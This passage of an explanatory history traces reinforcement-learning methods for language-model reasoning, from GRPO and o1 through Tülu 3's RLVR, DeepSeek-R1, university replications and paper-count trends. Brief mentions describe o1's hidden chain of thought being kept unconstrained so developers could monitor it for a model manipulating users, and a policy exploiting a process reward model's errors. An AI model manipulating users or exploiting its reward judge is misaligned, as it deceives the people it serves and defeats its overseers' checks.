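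The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later gave a further reason for dropping the critic. A model writing a long chain of reasoning may correct its earlier steps, which makes it hard to predict the final reward from the first half. In a test with a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its settings was left at the usual default. Tuning that setting brought PPO close to GRPO's accuracy, so GRPO's advantage in this test was mostly that it needed less computation and tuning.

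GRPO's simplicity has drawbacks. It gives every step in an answer the same credit, so it reinforces a bad step as much as a good one when the answer happens to end correctly. It also has to generate several answers to every question, so training on each question takes longer than in DPO.

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues used about 144,000 training questions and took the scores from a reward model built with the Math-Shepherd procedure, not from a verifier. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) accordingly calls GRPO an RLHF method. That description is loose, since the reward model learned to predict correctness rather than human preferences, but GRPO and verifiable rewards do have separate origins.

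### September 2024: what OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. In its chain of thought, the model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes this ability to "large-scale reinforcement learning" and gives extensive test results.

The most striking results for o1 came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. On the 2024 papers, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. o1-preview, the version first released to the public, solved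 44.6% with a single attempt.

OpenAI also published two graphs of AIME accuracy against computing power on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and also rose when the trained model thought for longer. Other researchers had already used extra computation at answer time, for instance by sampling many answers and taking a vote. The graphs suggested that a developer could train a model to make good use of extra thinking within a single answer.

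The announcement reports that the approach worked, and roughly how well, but gives few details of the method. It does not specify the reinforcement learning algorithm, whether the rewards came from verifiers or trained reward models, the training problems, the size of the model, or the amount of training.

OpenAI also hid the model's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary. One stated reason was safety. Developers might be able to monitor the chain for signs that a model was manipulating its user, but only if its reasoning was unconstrained. OpenAI therefore did not want to train "any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought", and it did not want users to see a chain without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Competitors could have trained their own models on visible chains.

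In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks, so reinforcement learning for reasoning had not produced a better chatbot in every respect.

### November 2024: Tülu 3 names RLVR

Two months later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the successor to Tülu 2. They wanted to give outsiders a complete modern recipe for post-training, starting from Meta's open Llama 3.1 models. They trained each model in three stages, not counting data preparation, which they treat as a stage of its own.

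The Tülu team began with instruction tuning on about 940,000 prompts. They then ran preference optimization on about 350,000 preference pairs, using a version of DPO that averages over the tokens in an answer, as SimPO does. Some of the pairs included answers from the Tülu model itself, and GPT-4o was the judge. The team had also tried PPO with a reward model, which did about as well as DPO but took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one.

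The last stage was new to the Tülu models. Lambert and colleagues kept the usual RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but a verifier supplied the reward, which was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Of just under 30,000 prompts, about half came from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The other half contained instructions that a program can check, such as to write exactly three paragraphs. The researchers used PPO rather than GRPO and initialized PPO's value network from a general reward model, so this stage still relied partly on preference training.

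They named the method RLVR. Lambert recalls that the original plan was to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" is the broader term because it includes coding problems, which can have many correct solutions that a program can check but no single true answer.

Lambert and colleagues called RLVR novel, but also described it as a simplified form of earlier methods, including STaR. They credited VinePPO, work led from the Mila institute in Montreal, with already training a model this way on mathematics alone. Tülu 3 added the name, a wider range of checkable tasks and evidence that the method could be part of training a general assistant. The table shows each model's scores after instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. The average covers all the researchers' tests, including safety. They added the largest model after the first release.

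| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

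DPO improved the two smaller models more than RLVR did, even in mathematics. On MATH, RLVR added 1.7 points to the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.5 from DPO, and its effect on the 70-billion-parameter model was barely noticeable. The largest model gained 7.4 points on MATH from RLVR, but part of that gain made up for a loss during DPO. The researchers had also prepared training questions that closely matched these tests. On this evidence, a reader of *Tülu 3* in November 2024 could reasonably have regarded RLVR as a finishing touch to preference optimization and not as its replacement.

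Tülu 3's modest result is probably due partly to the small scale of its training. Its standard settings called for 100,000 sampled answers of at most 2,048 tokens each. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter model, it sampled over five million answers (more than 10,000 steps of 512 answers each) and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

### January 2025: R1-Zero learns without worked examples

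DeepSeek's report on R1 appeared on 22 January 2025. On the same day, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported on a reasoning model called Kimi 1.5 that also did well on AIME. Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot did not release its model's weights.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two main models. To train the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped instruction tuning and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. In a short template, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. DeepSeek rewarded the model for a correct answer and for keeping to this format. Neither the template nor the reward specified how the model should reason.

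The roughly 80,000 training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a model could earn some rewards by guessing. The programming questions needed more preparation because contest sites do not publish all their test cases. For problems from two of these sites, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated tests, and kept the tests that known correct solutions passed and known wrong ones failed.

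DeepSeek chose these simple rewards after trying more elaborate ones. Process reward models were hard to use because a single step of reasoning was difficult to define and to judge, and the policy could easily exploit the judge's errors. The researchers also tried a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. But a text has far more possible continuations at each point than a board game has moves, and they could not train a value network good enough to guide the search. They add that these failures do not prove the approaches unworkable. The published recipe was simpler than much of what outsiders had tried in order to match o1.

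Training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%, averaged over many attempts. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, it reached 86.7%. The September version of o1 scored 74.4% and 83.3% on the same two measures. R1-Zero remained well behind that version in programming, with a Codeforces rating of 1,444 against 1,843.

The model's answers also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one example, an intermediate version stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started checking its work. The researchers present this as reasoning that emerged without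 anyone teaching it. The counts show that training made such passages more common, but not whether the passages helped the model find the answer or whether the base model could already have written them.

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and it mixed languages. DeepSeek had rewarded the model only for giving the right answer in the right format, not for readability.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

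DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages. The first, called a cold start, was instruction tuning on a few thousand long worked examples, largely from R1-Zero. The researchers kept correct, readable solutions, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then used these rewrites as patterns for rewriting more, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

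The researchers then used the resulting model to make data for another round of instruction tuning. They sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. For questions that a simple rule could not check, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, and retrained the original base model on the whole set. Finally, they ran a second round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiers for reasoning tasks with preference-trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

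R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. DeepSeek took the o1 figure from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing the model in China. The two 2024 exams have only 30 problems in total, so the difference is about a fifth of a problem and the models are effectively equal on this test. R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on another mathematics test, but lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%).

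The rise from 15.6% somewhat overstates what reinforcement learning added, because a pretrained model without post-training is bad at taking exams. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base with more ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%. Doubling that score is still a very large improvement. The questions may also have leaked into the base model's training data, which ran to July 2024, several months after the AIME papers came out. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but acknowledged that this would miss paraphrases. Better evidence comes from a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, where R1 scored 78.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2%.

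R1 also did well on chat tests, with a length-adjusted win rate of 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3. In the preprint, DeepSeek credits the general benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning, but R1 had also gone through new instruction tuning on writing tasks and training on preference rewards, and DeepSeek did not separate their effects. DeepSeek also praises R1's ability to follow formatting instructions, although R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval, 83.3 to 86.1.

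### Small models learn more from R1 than from practice

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples it had made for R1. This is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers, and it involved no reinforcement learning. The smallest model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score in the same comparison.

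To test whether reinforcement learning could match distillation, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the same way as R1-Zero. It reached 47.0%, while a Qwen model of the same size trained on R1's examples reached 72.6%. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is the more economical way to improve a small model, and that progress beyond the best existing models may still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

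This advice was awkward for university groups, which could seldom afford to train larger models. But DeepSeek also said in the preprint that it was leaving reinforcement learning on the distilled models "to the broader research community". It had found that this stage improved the models significantly further.

### September 2025: *Nature* and the cost of R1

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper on 17 September 2025. DeepSeek had let outside scientists examine its models for the review, which was unusual for an AI company. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a reviewer, thought DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", allowing others to check and improve its algorithms. Kambhampati also thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

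The main results had been public since January. The expanded account added practical details for repeating the work, including the number of training questions of each kind, how DeepSeek had prepared its examples, and the settings for the 32-billion-parameter experiment. In that experiment, the policy generated 16 answers to each question. The weight on the KL penalty was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point.

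In the new account, DeepSeek also attributed R1's vivid, humanlike reasoning mainly to the company's design choices, although the style had seemed to arise by itself. DeepSeek had written the cold-start examples in the first person because users found that more engaging, and it acknowledged that the style might lead people to trust the model more than they should.

The detail that attracted most attention was the price. As CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported, this was the company's first estimate of R1's training cost. It breaks down as follows, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H800 processor:

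| Part of the work | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the instruction-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total excludes the preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model and the base model itself, which cost about another $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Reinforcement learning cost little compared with pretraining, but it was expensive by the standards of academic preference research. R1-Zero used 512 processors for about 198 hours, more than a thousand times the processor time of a typical Zephyr experiment.

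### Open weights, closed data

DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and all six distilled models in January 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use, and encouraged others to train on R1's output. Scientific American reported that R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face by the time of the *Nature* article. Unlike o1, R1 showed its full chain of thought, so researchers could study it or make new training examples from it.

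Lambert lists R1 as having open weights but not open data. DeepSeek did not publish the full set of reinforcement learning questions, the 800,000 examples, or the code for its training system. The expanded paper describes the data in detail, including the 26,000 mathematics questions, but prints only a few examples.

Tülu 3 was more open than R1. Its developers had released their data, training code, evaluation tools and the intermediate models from each stage, so a university group that wanted to try RLVR had a complete, working example two months before R1. DeepSeek achieved a much stronger result and released the models, but outsiders still had to assemble the questions and write the software themselves.

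## 2025: how much research attention moved, and how quickly

The most detailed record of the move comes from Paper Espresso, a tool meant to help researchers keep up with their reading. It collects preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from a daily Hugging Face list where users vote for notable papers. Google's Gemini model summarizes each paper and gives it two or three topic labels and four to six keywords. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the 13,388 papers that the tool processed between May 2023 and April 2026. For each month, they calculated the fraction of papers on a topic that had a given keyword.

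About 25% of reinforcement learning papers had RLHF as a keyword in mid-2024, and about 65% had GRPO by early 2025. The keyword RLVR also became more common. Keywords in papers on large language models similarly shifted from RLHF and DPO toward GRPO, RLVR and chain of thought. By mid-2025, reinforcement learning was the most common topic in the collection, ahead of large language models and diffusion models.

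The change in keywords took less than a year, and R1 came out towards the end of that time. The dates "mid-2024" and "early 2025" are too vague to show how much of the change came before R1.

### Popular papers are a special sample

The daily list covers 2 to 3% of the papers on arXiv, where most AI preprints appear. Its share of AI papers must be higher, since arXiv also takes physics, mathematics and other subjects, but it is still a small selection made by enthusiasts. A competent new DPO variant posted in March 2025 could easily have gone unnoticed while researchers were reading about R1. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what researchers paid attention to than of what they worked on, and they probably exaggerate the shift.

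The figures also include both company and university work. The public dataset lists authors' names but not their employers, so the 65% figure is not for academics alone.

The labels may also exaggerate the contrast. Gemini assigns each paper only a handful of keywords, so a paper that trains a model with GRPO and compares the result with RLHF might be labeled only with GRPO. Du and colleagues don't report checking the labels against human ones.

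Finally, the percentages are shares of a growing topic. The collection has 1,268 papers on reinforcement learning, an average of 36 a month. Since the topic surged in 2025, the monthly number in mid-2024 was probably well below that, and a quarter of it would be fewer than ten papers. A few dozen new papers on GRPO could shrink RLHF's share drastically even if nobody stopped working on RLHF.

### An algorithm and a source of reward

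Du and colleagues describe the change as a pivot from preference-based to verifiable-reward training. They are probably right about the direction, but the 65% is a figure for GRPO, which works with any source of reward, and not for RLVR. All four combinations of the two main algorithms and the two sources of reward exist:

| | Reward from a verifier | Reward from a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | R1-Zero | DeepSeekMath |
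| PPO | Tülu 3 | InstructGPT |

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) is a more complicated case. It starts with pairs of items, one of which a community received better than the other, and uses GRPO to train a model to predict which item did better. It then uses GRPO to train a second model, which generates several outputs for each prompt. The first model compares these outputs two at a time, and the results become the second model's rewards.

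The second round is clearly preference optimization. The first is harder to classify. It is about people's preferences, but a program could check each prediction against the recorded outcome, as in RLVR. A keyword count would put both rounds under GRPO.

Counting GRPO papers can also miss work on RLVR. PACS, a September 2025 method that appears in Hugging Face's paper listings, trains on verifiable rewards and is an alternative to both PPO and GRPO. Given 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, a model trained with PACS solved 59.8% of the problems at least once, about 13 points more than with PPO and 14 more than with GRPO. Whether a count includes such a paper may depend on whether it covers papers that use GRPO only as a baseline.

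To measure RLVR itself, someone would have to record what produced the reward in each paper. Neither Du and colleagues nor the people who have counted conference papers did this.

### The conferences changed later

Conference papers take months to appear, but they are selected by reviewers rather than by readers' votes. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracts keywords from 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Of these conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general, ACL covers language, and CVPR covers computer vision.

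Khanbayov and Kurban examined whether topics grow gradually or in jumps. The number of papers with a keyword containing "language model" jumped from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew every year without a sudden break, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

That is nearly a ninefold increase, but the conferences grew eightfold, so reinforcement learning's share of the papers hardly changed. One reason is that the category covers all reinforcement learning research, including work on robots and games, which can hide a surge in one part of it. Another is that four of the five conferences gave researchers at most a few weeks to respond to R1. Reviews for ICLR 2025 were due on 4 November 2024, according to ICLR, so researchers had submitted their papers well before R1's release. Only NeurIPS, which takes submissions in May, gave them longer.

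The number of papers labeled "reasoning" grew much faster, from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025. However, Khanbayov and Kurban found no papers under this label in 2023, which is hard to believe given that the five conferences accepted more than 12,000 papers that year. The label seems to miss some of the work on reasoning, and part of its growth may reflect a change in the words authors use. It also includes work that doesn't involve reinforcement learning.

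ICLR offers a cleaner comparison because researchers submitted papers to its 2025 conference before R1's release and to its 2026 conference about eight months after it, in autumn 2025. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, lists the most common author keywords for each year. The capitalized and lower-case spellings of "reinforcement learning" add up to 436 papers in its *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* and 1,200 in its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*.

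| Keyword and source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and its subtopics, five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | 138 of 2,445 in 2017 (5.6%) | 1,202 of 19,800 in 2025 (6.1%) |
| Reasoning, five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | 47 of 14,399 in 2024 (0.3%) | 216 of 19,800 in 2025 (1.1%) |
| Reinforcement learning, ICLR submissions (Paper Copilot) | 436 of 11,672 for 2025 (3.7%) | 1,200 of 19,809 for 2026 (6.1%) |

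If reinforcement learning had only kept its share at ICLR, it would have had about 740 papers in 2026, so roughly 460 of the papers reflect growth beyond that of the conference itself. At ICML 2025, whose deadline fell about a week after R1's release, the share was still similar to that of the earlier ICLR. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists the keyword on 127 of 3,260 accepted papers, or 3.9%. These counts suggest that reinforcement learning's share of conference papers rose between early and late 2025, though they do not separate work with verifiers from work with reward models, or work on language models from work on robots.

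Comparisons across sources are much less reliable. For NeurIPS 2025, Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* shows 174 papers with the capitalized keyword, while Khanbayov and Kurban count 505, including subtopics such as offline and multi-agent reinforcement learning.

None of these sources gives a matching figure for preference training. The closest thing is one reader's tally of the 5,410 posters at ICLR 2026, in PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About*. Of these, 2,260 concerned language models or other foundation models (large models that serve many purposes). The blogger sorted this group by subject:

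| Subject | Posters | Share of the 2,260 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and test-time scaling | 941 | 41.6% |
| Alignment, RLHF and preference optimization | 503 | 22.3% |
| Safety, jailbreaks and red-teaming | 225 | 10.0% |

Jailbreaks are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. The categories overlap, so a poster on using preferences to improve reasoning could count twice. The reasoning category also includes tests of reasoning and methods that use more computation at answer time, so 941 is not a count of RLVR papers.

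About eight months after R1, reasoning was well ahead in the tally, but preference work was still a substantial field. The tally cannot show a change, because the blogger did not sort earlier conferences the same way.

The subject areas that authors choose when they submit are less helpful, because a paper on either preference training or RLVR could reasonably go in the largest area, foundation models. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by a user called root, lists 3,962 submissions in that area, 1,512 in alignment, fairness and safety, and 1,291 in reinforcement learning.

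### A smaller share of a larger field

A topic's share of research papers can fall sharply even as the number of papers about it grows. Suppose that university groups publish 200 papers on post-training in one year, 100 of them about preferences, and 480 the next year, 120 of them about preferences. The preference share has halved, from 50% to 25%, but the number of preference papers has risen by a fifth because the total has more than doubled.

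AI conferences have been growing so fast that a topic can lose share while still gaining submissions. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 submissions for 2026, up 68% from 11,603 the year before, though its figures differ slightly from Paper Copilot's. With that much growth, a topic would have had to lose more than 40% of its share of submissions before the number of submissions on it fell.

The poster tally allows a rough check over a longer period. ICLR 2024, which took submissions a few months after DPO came out, accepted 2,260 papers on all subjects, by coincidence the same as the number of language-model posters in 2026. The number of alignment and preference papers is very unlikely to have fallen between those two conferences, because it would have had to exceed the 2026 count of 503 in 2024, which is over 22% of everything accepted that year. A fall between 2025 and 2026 remains possible, because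 ICLR 2025 accepted 3,704 papers, and 503 would be only about 14% of them.

In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped 104,482 papers from 22 conferences by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Preference alignment and reasoning were among the fastest-growing topics, and each passed 200 papers a year by 2025.

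Xue and colleagues' data for 2025, however, include almost none of NeurIPS, the one large machine learning conference that year whose authors had had time to react to R1. The data cover 7,269 papers from five conferences, including ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. By Khanbayov and Kurban's count, ICLR and ICML alone published 7,105 papers that year, and NeurIPS published another 5,286. Xue and colleagues therefore have good evidence that preference research was still growing when R1 appeared, but much less about what happened next.

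They also found that the number of papers using the mathematics problem sets MATH and GSM8K had risen sharply since 2023. Interest in reasoning was growing alongside interest in preferences well before R1, although many of those papers may have used the problems only to test a model.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, searched Google Scholar for the phrase "reward model" and found that the number of papers containing it was still rising quickly in 2025. This count adds little evidence about how far attention moved, because papers on RLVR also use the phrase, if only to explain that the method does without a reward model.

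*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) covers 8 papers from 2024 and 109 from 2025, and describes the increase as an "explosive surge". The ICLR keywords confirm that research grew, but growth across the field was far less than fourteenfold. The survey's counts depend on which papers it selected, and a survey published in early 2026 on a young subject will draw mostly on the previous year.

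Preference research continued into 2026. Hugging Face's list of accepted ICML 2026 papers includes *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, which is about training a model directly from conflicting preferences. The list includes authors' keywords but no totals by subject, so anyone who wants those totals would have to count the papers.

On balance, there is good evidence that preference optimization's share of papers fell, at least among popular preprints on reinforcement learning, but no good evidence that the number of preference-optimization papers fell.

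### Whether the same people moved

Annual counts also cannot show whether researchers changed subject. In the example, the number of preference papers rose from 100 in the first year to 120 in the second. Suppose each paper in a given year came from a different research group. All 100 original groups might have continued, with 20 new ones joining them. Or 60 might have left for RLVR while 40 stayed and 80 new ones arrived. The totals and shares would be the same in both cases, but only in the second would a large part of the field have moved to RLVR.

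New researchers can change the shares even if nobody switches methods. For example, a doctoral student whose first paper, in 2025, used GRPO adds to GRPO's share. Established researchers can also write more papers than before. ICLR's organizers have limited every author to 20 submissions for 2027, and those who have never published at a major conference to one, evidently because they worry about both kinds of growth. These limits will make the 2027 totals hard to compare with 2026's.

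To find out who moved, one could take everyone who published on preference optimization in 2023 and 2024 and look at what they published afterwards. Du and colleagues analyzed topics rather than individual authors, but their public dataset would allow a first attempt. It links keywords to the names of 51,036 authors, though only for papers that were popular on Hugging Face.

Such a study would also need a category for people who did both, like the Tülu 3 team, who used DPO and RLVR on the same models.

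## 2025: universities reproduce and modify the R1 method

DeepSeek described how it trained R1 but did not release the training questions, worked examples or code. Within days, university groups, often working with companies, were recreating them, and by March they were correcting its training algorithm. Most groups followed the R1-Zero method, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, or made their own distilled models. None of the best-known projects repeated all four stages of R1's training, the last of which uses reward models trained on preferences.

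### From a number puzzle to ten base models

TinyZero was online by 24 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek's report. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, led the project. The team trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series to play Countdown, a television game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A program can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. The training script for a 3-billion-parameter model needs two processors, and the team put the cost at under $30. The Independent's headline, "DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game", overstates the result, because the team had shown that R1-Zero's method works on one kind of puzzle and had not built a general reasoning model.

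A day later, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) posted SimpleRL. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 problems from MATH. They wrote that they had run many of the experiments before R1 came out, so at least one university group was moving towards RLVR without DeepSeek's example.

In March the same group, now with researchers from TikTok and a Beijing university, tried the method on ten base models from four families. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 problems. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 10.6% to 22.0% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

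University researchers also changed DeepSeek's method. They dropped the reward for correct formatting, because weak models often found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, and penalizing them discouraged useful attempts. They gave weaker models easier problems, since Mistral 7B almost never solved the hard ones and its training collapsed. General instruction tuning before reinforcement learning hurt results. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 49.6% when reinforcement learning started from the base model, but 34.0% when it started after 4,000 steps of instruction tuning. Instruction tuning had helped in preference training, where Zephyr did badly without it.

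According to the project's code repository, *simpleRL reason*, training a 7- or 14-billion-parameter model took 16 H100 processors about 15 hours, or 240 processor-hours. The 32-billion-parameter model took 64 processors a day and a half, or about 2,300 processor-hours. At the $2 per processor-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own processors, these runs would cost about $480 and $4,600.

### Matching DeepSeek from the same base model

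DeepSeek's own experiment with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, which gave outside researchers a baseline. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company StepFun, which supplied the computers, scored slightly higher. It used PPO instead of GRPO, about 129,000 problems, a reward for correct answers only, and no KL penalty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of TikTok's owner ByteDance, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong, reached 50% with a modified GRPO and 17,000 problems.

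| Project, all starting from Qwen2.5-32B | Institutions | Algorithm | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | HKUST, TikTok, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | GRPO | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek's experiment | DeepSeek | GRPO | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | StepFun, Tsinghua | PPO | 48.1 |
| DAPO | ByteDance, Tsinghua, Hong Kong | Modified GRPO | 50 |

The gap between the HKUST result and the others probably reflects scale more than method. HKUST trained on 8,000 problems and cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, while Yu and colleagues allowed 20,480. Hu and colleagues found that scores soon stopped improving when they trained on the 7,500 problems in MATH, but kept rising with a set of 57,000.

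Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but their steps were much larger, and they sampled roughly twice as many answers in total. Each step used 64 answers to each of 128 questions, or 8,192 answers, so their 1,200 steps used 9.8 million.

### Rebuilding the worked examples

Other groups worked on distillation. Hugging Face started Open-R1 as a community effort to supply what DeepSeek had withheld. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes Open-R1's main dataset, which has 220,000 mathematics problems, each with two to four solutions written by R1. A program checked most of the solutions, and a Llama model judged 12%.

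Outsiders reproduced distillation, the last step of DeepSeek's R1 work, more completely than any other part. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scores 72.6% on AIME 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, models of the same size trained on two open datasets, AM and Light-R1, score 72.7% and 73.0%. R1 generated the worked examples in both datasets, so these groups used DeepSeek's own model as the teacher.

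DeepSeek had left reinforcement learning on its distilled models to other researchers. DeepScaleR, a Berkeley project, applied it to a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters and reported that the result surpassed o1-preview. Light-R1 then had DeepScaleR's model attempt a million problems and kept about 76,000 that the model usually failed.

### Why GRPO lengthened wrong answers

R1-Zero's answers had grown longer throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025), written at the National University of Singapore, Singapore Management University and the company laboratory Sea AI Lab, attributed part of the growth to two divisions in GRPO's formula.

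GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers, which divides each answer's advantage by its length. In the earlier example of eight answers, two of them correct, the correct answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Each token therefore receives −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. As a result, training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers it favours short ones, but a model that is mostly wrong will tend to write longer answers.

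The other division is by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage. If only one is correct, or only one is wrong, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples every advantage. This gives more weight to questions that the model finds very hard or very easy. The effect grows with the size of the group. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the factor at up to ten for groups of 64 to 128 answers.

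Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". The advantage is now just the reward minus the group's mean, and every answer is divided by the same constant, such as the maximum length. With a constant of 1,000, the weights per token are:

| Answer | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0173 | +0.00075 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.00173 | +0.00075 |
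| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0058 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | −0.00025 |

The important change is that a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its answer. The overall scale matters little, since the learning rate can make up for it.

GRPO learns more from evenly split questions than from nearly decided ones, even though dividing by the standard deviation narrows the relative difference. Ignoring signs, the eight advantages add up to 5.3 when one answer is correct and to 8 when four are. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates the harm done by the division when it describes GRPO as responding most strongly to nearly decided questions and hardly at all to contested ones. That description fits the factor by which GRPO multiplies each advantage, but not a question's total influence. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO,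 and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows more generally that the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives the size of GRPO's update for that group.

In a comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's answers kept getting longer after its rewards had nearly levelled off, while Dr. GRPO's did not. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO was about as accurate but its wrong answers were much shorter, which saved computation. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including those behind the first SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Correcting it does not necessarily change a study's conclusions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that rerunning an experiment with the unbiased version produced the same trends.

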